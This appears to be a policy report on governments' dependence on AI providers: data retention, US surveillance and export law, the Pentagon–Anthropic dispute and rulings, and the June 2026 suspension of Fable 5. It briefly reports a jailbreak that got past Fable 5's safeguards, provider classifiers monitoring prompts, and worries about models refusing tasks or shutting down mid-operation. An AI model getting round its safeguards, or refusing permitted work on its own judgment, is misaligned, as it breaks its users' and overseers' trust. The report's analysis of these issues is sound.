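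A provider can also learn of an operation through its contract. Michael stated that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to a usage limit. Anthropic denies that it ever asked for a role in approving operations. But any contract that did require such a call would give the provider advance notice of the most sensitive operations, no matter how well the customer had isolated its network.

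### How OpenAI, Google and xAI supply classified networks

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their technology on its classified networks (Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*). One of the two types of network holds information classified up to the secret level (Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, 2026). All eight agreements are for "lawful operational use", according to DefenseScoop (2026), but the companies appear to keep different amounts of control.

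OpenAI seems to keep the most visibility and control. It runs and updates its own safety stack, and uses its classifiers to check independently that nobody crosses its limits on mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) adds that engineers with security clearances will help the government, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". The agreement did not cover the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, which would need a new agreement.

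A classifier can check for misuse only if it processes what officers ask or what the model answers. OpenAI may therefore be able to see and block things that Anthropic could not. OpenAI does not explain whether its cleared staff can read prompts that the classifiers flag, or whether the Pentagon must approve changes to the classifiers. Michael feared that Anthropic would interfere with a model during an operation, yet the Pentagon accepted safeguards from OpenAI that might do so by mistake. One likely reason is that OpenAI agreed to "all lawful purposes" in its contract and Anthropic did not.

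OpenAI's control may also be weaker than its statement suggests. In a leaked internal memorandum, Amodei called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", though he wrote this just after losing the Pentagon's business to OpenAI, so his opinion is hardly neutral. OpenAI criticised other companies for removing safeguards and relying mainly on usage policies, which fits what Lin found about Claude Gov. Both approaches have drawbacks, since a provider must either observe how a customer uses its model or take the customer's word for it.

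Google has apparently agreed to less control than OpenAI. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Google will adjust its safety settings at the government's request. The agreement obliges Google to "assist" with the filters, which suggests that the Pentagon still needs Google's engineers to change them. The reported wording, quoted by 9to5Google, gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Fortune (2026) reports that Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly called these terms shameful after trying for two months to prevent the deal. Google has said it remains committed to the view that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

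Less is known about xAI than about the other providers. The company, now part of SpaceX (Senator Warren's office, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, 2026), does not appear to have said publicly who runs the safeguards on its classified models or whether its staff work alongside the users. This matters because xAI has abruptly changed the public version of Grok in the past. The Pentagon can test such a change before it reaches any officer if its copy is as static as Claude Gov was, but not if xAI can rewrite the operating instructions from outside.

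### What hosted access shows the provider

A foreign ministry with an ordinary Claude subscription gets none of this isolation. The commercial models have safeguards that monitor for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has also kept all prompts to its most capable models, and their answers, for at least 30 days by default. This policy began with Fable 5 and still applies to its successor, Fable 5.2.

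According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the rule applies even if the customer reaches the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Automated systems review the stored text for harmful content. Anthropic then deletes it, unless it is part of a safety investigation or the law requires the company to keep it.

Anthropic says it stores requests because some misuse becomes visible only across many of them. The company adds in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that stored data helps it study jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. This is sensible, but a month of requests would be just as useful to someone trying to work out what a ministry is planning.

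Anthropic relaxed its data retention requirement after businesses objected. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that OpenAI had announced a system the month before for monitoring its models without keeping customers' prompts. Anthropic now lets eligible customers use the Fable models for internal work without retention for a limited time. They are then meant to move to a system that can keep the monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls. Anthropic is introducing that system in phases from autumn 2026.

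The default retention period remains 30 days, so a ministry would have to find out whether it is eligible for an arrangement without retention. Even then, Anthropic's real-time safeguards check all traffic, and the company can withdraw the arrangement. A promise not to keep prompts also doesn't prevent access to them, because the model has to process each one in readable form and whoever controls the computers could usually copy it.

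### How far American law reaches

The CLOUD Act of 2018 grew out of a case in which Microsoft refused to give American prosecutors emails that it stored in Ireland. The Act requires communications and cloud companies under US jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever in the world they store it. It clearly covers the big cloud hosts and very probably covers an AI company that runs its model for customers. Storing prompts in a Frankfurt data centre therefore gives a ministry little legal protection by itself.

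The Act has limits, however. To get the content of messages, prosecutors generally need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause that the data contains evidence of a crime. In some circumstances, the company can ask a court to cancel or narrow a demand. The Act is better suited to investigating bribery than to learning a foreign government's position in a trade negotiation.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which was written for intelligence rather than prosecution, is more worrying for a foreign ministry. Congress has to renew it periodically, but while it is in force, the US government can compel American companies to help it collect the communications of foreigners abroad. The information it may seek includes anything that bears on the conduct of American foreign affairs, which covers much of what a foreign ministry writes. A special court approves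 the general rules for this collection but not each target, and the companies have to keep it secret. No known case shows that American agencies have used either law to read a foreign government's AI prompts, but such a case could easily remain unknown because of this secrecy.

How much the American government could obtain depends partly on what the provider keeps. If the provider keeps prompts for 30 days, the government could obtain the past month's questions and answers at once, but if it keeps nothing, the government could obtain only what the ministry sends after the demand. Microsoft, for example, lets customers hold their own encryption keys, but this protects stored files better than prompts, which the model has to read. A local operator such as S3NS offers more protection if it alone controls the prompts and is outside American jurisdiction, because the American developer then has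 nothing to hand over.

### What questions alone reveal

A simple calculation shows roughly how much an observer can infer from questions that contain no secrets. Suppose a government is considering ending an agreement that lets the United States use one of its air bases. An observer in Washington thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that it will. The foreign ministry then asks a model how much notice the agreement requires.

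Suppose a government that intended to leave would ask this in a given month with a probability of 90 per cent, and one that intended to stay would ask it with a probability of 10 per cent, perhaps for a routine review. The observer should now put the chance of withdrawal at

0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.32.

A week later the ministry asks for a draft letter giving notice. If a government that intends to leave has a 60 per cent chance of asking for one, and any other government a 2 per cent chance, the probability that this government intends to leave rises to 93 per cent. This assumes that, among governments with the same intention, those that asked the first question are no more likely to request the letter. The ministry has told the model nothing about its intention, and the text of the agreement may even be public.

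Questions can also reveal how much a government would accept. If officials ask what tariffs of 10, 12 and then 15 per cent would cost their economy, but never ask about 20, the other side may guess their limit. A question about how many days of gas a neighbour has in storage shows that the ministry asking it doesn't know. Even an observer who cannot read the questions may learn something from their number and timing, for example if a defence ministry's use triples on a Sunday night.

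The ministry can make such inferences harder by asking questions it doesn't need. If it routinely asked for draft notices under agreements it meant to keep, raising the 2 per cent to 30, the observer's estimate after both questions would be about 49 per cent instead of 93. Software could send these decoys with little effort, but they would have to resemble real work in detail and timing, and the ministry would have to keep sending them when nothing was happening.

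A rule against entering secret information helps less because officials apply it to each question separately, while an observer can combine a month's worth of questions.

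## Usage terms, switching costs and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A provider that can neither read a government's questions nor alter the installed model can still influence the government's decisions by forbidding a use in the contract, refusing to renew the contract or withholding the next version of the model. How much the government will concede to avoid such a refusal depends on what it would lose by changing providers, which is the switching cost plus the value of whatever the current provider's model does better than its rivals.

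Suppose a defence ministry has two years left on a contract, and its provider forbids a use worth $20 million a year that a rival would allow. Moving to the rival would cost $12 million for rebuilding software, $8 million for testing and security approval, and $10 million in delayed work. For the ministry's other work, the current model is worth $15 million a year more than the rival's. Leaving would therefore cost 30 + 2 × 15 = $60 million, while accepting the ban costs 2 × 20 = $40 million. The ministry does better to stay, and the provider could impose up to $20 million in further costs over the two years before leaving became the better choice.

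In general, a ministry should accept a term that costs it C if

C < S + (V − R),

where S is the switching cost, V is the value of the current model over the rest of the contract and R is the value of the best rival's model, both leaving out the disputed use. If the ministry had kept a second model tested and ready, S might fall from $30 million to $8 million. Leaving would then cost $38 million, and the provider would have to give way or lose the customer. The same would happen if the rival's model caught up, because leaving would then cost only the original $30 million.

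Withholding a new version puts pressure on a ministry more slowly. Suppose the old version is worth $1 million less than an up-to-date model in the first month, $2 million less in the second, and so on. The total loss reaches $21 million after six months, passes the $30 million switching cost in the eighth month, and reaches $78 million after a year. A ministry that can change providers in six months therefore has little to fear if it starts at once. A late refusal to renew is more dangerous. A ministry that needs six months to switch, but learns of the refusal two months before its contract ends, will have no model for four months.

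If the ministry leaves, the provider also loses its profit on the contract. If that profit would be $25 million, a provider that cares only about money will drop any restriction worth less than that to it, as long as it believes the ministry would really leave. A provider that refuses on principle may accept the loss.

### From a $200 million agreement to a removal order

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon asked for new terms, while Anthropic wanted to keep two of the existing ones. Judge Lin's August ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) gives the fullest chronology. Their July 2025 agreement was worth up to $200 million and was to run for two years. Anthropic's usage policy for military users was already looser than its commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but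 it had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. From 4 December, Amodei and Under Secretary Michael exchanged draft contract language by email.

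On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made the demand general policy by ordering "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. A provider that accepts this language gives up its own usage policy, so the law becomes the only limit on what the customer may do. In secret work, the government's own lawyers usually decide what the law allows, and the provider may never learn what they decided.

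Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account is undisputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

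Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the US military could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence.

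Michael wrote the memorandum justifying the designation afterwards, on 2 March, and Hegseth made the formal determinations under two different laws on 3 March. Lawfare found only one publicly reported earlier use of either law, in September 2025. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

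The Pentagon and Anthropic never reached a deal. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its departments to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days, by 1 September, and extended the ban to defence contractors' work for the Pentagon. Anthropic sued on 9 March, challenging one designation in San Francisco and the other in Washington.

### Continued use after the break

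The announcement that ended the relationship also required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. According to the D.C. Circuit's docket, Anthropic pointed out in its first emergency motion that the Pentagon was contradicting itself by requiring the company to keep providing Claude while forbidding other contractors to use it.

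Civilian agencies stopped using Claude much faster than the Pentagon. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access immediately, and the General Services Administration did the same on the AI platform it runs for other agencies. Within about a week, the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models. These agencies probably used Claude mostly for office work and programming, which another model could take over. The Pentagon, by contrast, had built it into Maven and other classified systems, where every replacement needed testing and approval. Switching could still be difficult for civilian agencies, however. On 2 March, the Department of Health and Human Services was still telling its staff to find out what depended on Claude.

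Six more months of military use is good evidence that the Pentagon's switching cost was high, though it does not show how high. Any large organisation would phase out such a system gradually. Anthropic had also offered several times to help with the move if the Pentagon preferred another vendor, and a provider that withdrew abruptly would have made the switch harder. The Pentagon's deadline gives a rough lower limit on the switching cost, because the Pentagon considered Claude an unacceptable risk to national security but still judged that removing it at once would be worse. Even 180 days was too short, since about a tenth of the classified work still had to be moved on 10 September.

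The government's interest in Mythos, the model Anthropic announced in April 2026, suggests that it had a capability rivals lacked. According to news reports that Anthropic gave Lin's court, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Mythos around the middle of that month. Amodei and senior White House officials met on 17 April to discuss working together on it. Because Mythos was new, switching costs cannot explain why an agency would start using it weeks after the Pentagon had excluded its maker. Most likely, the agency wanted the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws more than it feared the company.

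### Whether a supplier may refuse a lawful use

Hegseth's side of the argument starts from democratic control. Americans elect the president and the Congress that writes the laws of war and surveillance, but they did not elect Anthropic. A company's exclusions are also imprecise. Officers may disagree with the company about when surveillance becomes "mass" surveillance, or how much human involvement stops a weapon from being autonomous. Officers who have to guess how the company will interpret its policy may avoid uses that everybody would have accepted. The problem grows with the number of suppliers, because a military that let each one write its own exclusions would have to keep track of them all during a war.

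Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the Washington court's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. The concern is serious, but an "any lawful use" clause does little to address it, because Claude would still have had its trained refusals if Anthropic had signed.

Amodei's emails to Michael gave mostly practical reasons. He wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He presented the limits as based on Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail, and accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military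 decisions. But Anthropic also told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

A customer should treat the practical and moral reasons differently. Anthropic knows more than the Pentagon about how often Claude misidentifies things or behaves strangely in unfamiliar situations, so its warning about weapons deserves some deference. The Pentagon can also test that warning, which should lapse if later models become reliable enough. The argument about surveillance law is mainly political. An AI company may well be right that the law is out of date, but it has no special authority to say what should replace it, and Congress could settle the matter by statute.

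Both sides agreed that the Pentagon could buy from someone else, and a supplier's refusal does not prevent a use if the customer has another supplier ready. Hegseth's remark about his many other vendors therefore fits badly with his later accusation that Anthropic wanted to "seize veto power". The accusation was closer to the truth in the short run, because while Claude was the only such model in the Pentagon's classified cloud, Anthropic's refusal of a classified use would have blocked that use until the Pentagon had a replacement. How far a refusal amounts to a veto depends on switching costs, which a government can reduce without forcing anyone to sell.

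### The disputed approval role

Michael's most damaging charge was that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". If true, a company would have been deciding on individual operations. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the two exclusions. Michael later explained that he meant a real-time call. By his account of the December 2025 meeting, Anthropic would require one for any exception to an exclusion.

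This explanation weakens the charge but does not make it baseless. Anthropic might have seen an exception as a concession, because it would have given the Pentagon more freedom than the flat ban in its existing contract. But if the best response to a night attack needed an excluded use, an officer would have to reach someone at Anthropic and wait for an answer. For that use, the company would be approving an operation. Michael and Anthropic could therefore both be describing the same conversation honestly. However, Michael's account comes from a declaration he made during the lawsuit, and by then he had called Anthropic a hostile party in writing.

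The two sides also disagree about the executive who asked a contractor about Claude's part in the capture of Maduro. Michael treated the question as a challenge to the operation. Lin noted that the record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability to do the work, about law and morality, or about something else, and Michael identified no attempt to stop Claude's use. The D.C. Circuit's majority gave the episode far more weight, describing a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude from an ongoing operation, which left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as needed.

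A ban with exceptions at the provider's discretion gives the provider more influence than an absolute ban, even though it looks more generous, because the provider can treat each request differently. A government that wants flexibility would do better to agree on the exceptions in advance.

### Two laws and two rulings

On 27 August Lin ruled that the designation before her court was unlawful. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Both rulings stand for now, because appeals from Lin's court go to the Ninth Circuit, not the D.C. Circuit.

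| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10, on Pentagon procurement | Section 4713 of Title 41, part of a 2018 act on federal procurement |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the risk is | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion of a national security system | Sabotage, malicious functions, extraction of data or other manipulation of an IT product |
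| Actions under review | The designation, Trump's ban on federal use and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | The exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain |
| Reason for the government's action | To punish public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term |
| Notice to Anthropic | Came too late, with no emergency to justify the delay | Prompt, with a fair chance to object |

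The wording of the laws explains part of the difference. Lin read section 3252 as covering covert acts by hostile parties, which is how the Pentagon's 2012 instructions had described the risk. A company that openly insists on a contract term is not an adversary in that sense. Section 4713 has no such requirement. The majority relied on the trained restrictions that had made Claude refuse some government tasks. Read alone, "manipulate" can cover such restrictions. But it comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, so a court could reasonably limit it to similar conduct.

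Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the majority's decision on this definition. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that she had sharply criticised Hegseth's decision at the May hearing, while her colleagues Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao focused on how unpredictable AI models are. Rao called the model a "fundamental black box", a description that applies equally to the models that replaced it.

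The courts also disagreed about why the government acted, which differences in statutory wording can't explain. Lin relied on the government's own words. Michael had written that the risk rose because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth's announcement accused the company of arrogance and attacked its ideology. Nobody in the Pentagon had recorded a concern about sabotage before the dispute became public, and the memorandum justifying the designation came one business day after Hegseth announced it. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of a critic, which violates the First Amendment.

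The D.C. Circuit's majority instead saw a buyer rejecting a supplier over a contract term it considered essential. The judges had taken a similar view in April, when they declined to suspend the designation during the case. In their order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), they wrote that Anthropic's refusal had prompted Hegseth's determination. They also weighed the harm to "a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

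The majority's account explains why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude. It explains less well why Trump banned the Department of Veterans Affairs from using it, or why Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from companies whose work with it had no military purpose. Lin's case covered those orders, but the majority's did not, and they make punishment a more natural explanation. The government conceded that Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic had no legal basis.

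The courts also disagreed about procedure. Both laws require the government to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and Lin found only boilerplate statements to that effect. She also found that the risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence rather than from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. In urgent national security cases, Section 4713 lets the government postpone notice and hear the supplier's objections later. The Pentagon did so, and *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the Pentagon reaffirmed its decision on 3 June.

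For now the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its supply chain, while Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the boycott. The exclusion affects contractors less broadly than Hegseth's announcement suggested. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that, in the San Francisco case, the Justice Department said contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Under a general licence, they could even use it to write software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon prohibited this by other means. The department was describing the designation that Lin later struck down, so contractors cannot be sure that the same limits apply to the surviving designation.

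On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a prediction, and full appeals courts rarely rehear cases. But a rehearing is more likely than usual here because the case has a dissent, a conflicting ruling from another court and consequences for every technology company that sells to the government.

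*D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, objects mainly to the ruling's effect on other suppliers. It argues that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. CCIA supported Anthropic in court, and its members have an obvious interest in a narrow definition. Still, if the ruling stands, a provider that discloses the restrictions it trains into its model gives the Pentagon grounds to exclude it, while one that keeps quiet about them may escape notice. That would discourage disclosure, which a government should encourage if it wants to know how its advice is slanted.

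### The American government's own leverage

The Pentagon's most useful power was its ordinary ability to buy from someone else, which Anthropic never disputed. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, observed that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through normal procurement. Several large American companies wanted the business, and eight of them accepted the language the Pentagon wanted, which allowed "lawful operational use", leaving Anthropic nearly alone in not accepting it. Any customer with several good suppliers has some of this leverage.

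The designations also let the government harm Anthropic's business outside the contract. The company estimated that the government's measures, if fully enforced, would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. More than a hundred alarmed business customers contacted it. One partner replaced Claude with a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which is not a defence agency. Anthropic was trying to prove harm, so its estimates may be high. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after she had suspended the measures.

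Anthropic knew of the threat when it refused, so the extra pressure did not achieve its immediate purpose. The Pentagon may have aimed it partly at other companies. The ministry in the earlier example loses $20 million more by leaving than by accepting the provider's ban. But if it expects three other providers to demand restrictions costing it $10 million each unless it makes a stand, leaving also saves it $30 million and becomes worthwhile. A government with many suppliers therefore has more reason to hold firm than its dispute with any one of them suggests.

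A government that punishes one AI supplier to deter others also risks discouraging people from reporting problems with the models it relies on for advice. In a brief supporting Anthropic, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage open debate among those who best understand the technology's dangers. If an engineer at a rival company finds that a model exaggerates threats in war games, the engineer or the company may now hesitate to say so. The Pentagon would then get easier contract terms but less honest information about the product.

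In theory, the Defense Production Act would have given the government both the model and the terms it wanted. It could have worked quite well for the copy of Claude the Pentagon already had, because the exclusions were purely contractual and an order setting them aside would have required nothing more from the company. An order to train a new version without certain refusals would have been much harder to enforce. The government would have depended on the skill and good faith of engineers who objected to the work, and could not easily have checked whether they had done their best. Hegseth never issued such an order, and no court has decided whether the Act can force a company to retrain a model.

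Threatening to use the Act also undermined the case for the designation, because a company cannot easily be both essential to national defence and too dangerous to supply it. Lin treated the two threats, made at the same meeting, as evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage. The government's lawyers weakened the case further by arguing that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. If so, the danger would have remained even if Anthropic had accepted "all lawful uses" or been compelled to keep supplying models.

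The American government can therefore impose very large losses on a domestic provider, and can probably remove the contractual limits on an existing copy of a model. Its powers are much less suited to getting an unwilling company to do the good work that strategic advice requires.

### Governments without jurisdiction over the provider

A foreign government has no such powers over an American company, so its leverage is mainly the profit the company makes from their contract. A ministry whose contract is worth $25 million to the provider can threaten to take away only that much, whereas Trump and Hegseth could threaten billions.

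A government with a large market has more bargaining power. The European Union can set conditions for selling AI there and fine companies that break them, so providers have reason to stay on good terms with it. This leverage is weaker when a provider refuses a defence ministry a particular use, because a regulator can punish a company for how it sells a model, but the refusal breaks no rule. Closing the market to the provider would also deprive European businesses of the model, at a far higher cost than the ministry would bear by switching providers.

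Some governments could instead put pressure on the provider's home state. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, whose machines the leading chipmakers need, and other countries host American military bases or large data centres. But using this leverage in a dispute over a usage policy would turn a commercial disagreement into a diplomatic crisis, so threats to use it would not be very believable. Allied governments could more plausibly negotiate together. Ten ministries with contracts like the one above could threaten to withdraw $250 million, although each would still have to pay its own switching costs.

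A foreign government also starts with worse terms, because the commercial version of Claude comes with a usage policy that forbids more than the one Anthropic wrote for the Pentagon. The provider's principles may not protect that government's citizens either. Anthropic risked billions of dollars to keep its ban on mass surveillance of Americans, but the ban did not cover anyone else, and the same policy expressly allowed foreign intelligence analysis.

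If the foreign ministry asked for "any lawful use" language of its own, it would first have to specify whose law it meant. A use that is lawful in Warsaw or Seoul may still break an American rule that binds the provider, and the provider will normally obey its home state. The Straits Times' *American AI dominance is going to create new issues for sovereignty* (2026), a column by Ross Douthat, argues that if American-made and American-regulated models spread through the world's economies, Washington will control the "on-off switch". Even if the provider accepted all of a foreign ministry's terms, the ministry could still have no say over how the American government uses that switch.

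## When a foreign government stops the supply

Political scientists described the power behind Douthat's "on-off switch" before governments began to consult language models. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how states use international networks to coerce each other. Networks that carry money, goods or information tend to develop a few hubs with far more connections than the rest. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and can cut others off from the network (the "chokepoint effect").

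To cut off another country, a state needs jurisdiction over the hub and also laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. When the United States and its allies agreed, they could use SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment instructions between banks, both to monitor other countries and to cut them off. On the internet, the United States could make companies hand over information without its allies' consent, but it had no institutions for ordering them to exclude another country.

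Most leading AI providers outside China are American, so the US government can give them orders without an ally's consent. American surveillance law already gave it ways to learn what foreigners ask these providers' models. Until June 2026, it was unclear whether the government could also legally make a provider cut foreigners off.

The theory fits AI less well in one respect. A ministry can change its AI model on its own, whereas a bank cannot easily leave SWIFT, which is useful only if other banks use it too. A ministry that is cut off from a model loses only that model's advantage over the best one it can still get, plus the time and money needed to switch. This supports an objection from the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, discussed by Farrell and Newman, that global networks have several possible hubs and that imbalances between them shrink over time. But several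 American providers count as separate hubs only in a commercial dispute, since one US order can bind them all.

### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against its use for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got around its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

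After the US government learned of Amazon's report, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, requiring it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. This applied to foreign nationals abroad and in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

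The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to tell a single company, in confidence, that it needs a licence to export something. The letter became public only because Bloomberg published it four days later. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the rule Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order covered foreign nationals from every country. Commerce also cited a statute that permits interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

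It is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Under American rules, releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as one. But someone who sends Fable 5 a prompt never sees its weights or source code, and the Bureau of Industry and Security has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can extract some of the technology by training its own model on a large number of Fable's answers, a process called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this unconvincing because people can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

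These legal doubts did not help foreign users. Anthropic complied the same evening, and a legal technology company sued on 23 June, a week before the controls ended. The doubts are also weaker when a government wants its own copy of a model, because giving someone access to the weights probably counts as releasing technology. The US government would therefore have a stronger legal case for blocking a new version meant for a foreign ministry's isolated network, but it could not remotely switch off a version already running there.

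The order concerned cybersecurity safeguards and was not aimed at the advice any particular state received; it treated British and Russian users alike. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions another possible motive, fear that a group linked to China might access Mythos through the jailbreak, but this rests on anonymous sources.

BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's "evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House beforehand (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler also said that such a letter, unlike an export licence, did not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. The US government could therefore cut off its allies without consulting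 the State Department, which is responsible for relations with them.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and that the vulnerabilities in the demonstration the company had seen were minor and already known. It also argued that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would halt almost all new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so under a statute with a transparent and fair process.

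Anthropic later reported that less capable models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. If so, a foreign attacker could have got the same help from a model the order did not cover. Anthropic stood to gain from this result, but it said the government's testers at CAISI agreed that Fable 5's safeguards had been extremely strong even before the company changed them.

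### The price of lifting the controls

On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for an approved list of organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list had more than 100 organisations, all American companies or federal agencies. The permission also covered foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic, according to the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day.

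In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for Fable, Mythos and future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power to help test them.

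Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. It also flags more harmless programming requests, which Opus 4.8 answers instead. Foreign customers therefore got Fable 5 back on somewhat worse terms, after negotiations they took no part in.

Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. The changes Anthropic describes all concern security, and there is no sign that officials asked for changes to the model's answers about foreign policy. But if a government can keep a model off the market until its provider makes changes, it could make such a request in private.

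While the controls were in force, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, but said in a blog post that it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

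OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, about two weeks after the limited release, and said that the government had approved the release. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official denied this and said that the government neither required nor granted permission. The official pointed to Trump's 2 June executive order, which asks companies to show the government powerful new models before release but rules out mandatory licensing. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reports that Altman did not say what the changes were.

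OpenAI's cooperation may have been legally voluntary, but the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. When a congressman asked whether the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models' distribution. A foreign government may therefore lose access to a model because of a private request that its diplomats never see.

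### What government users lost

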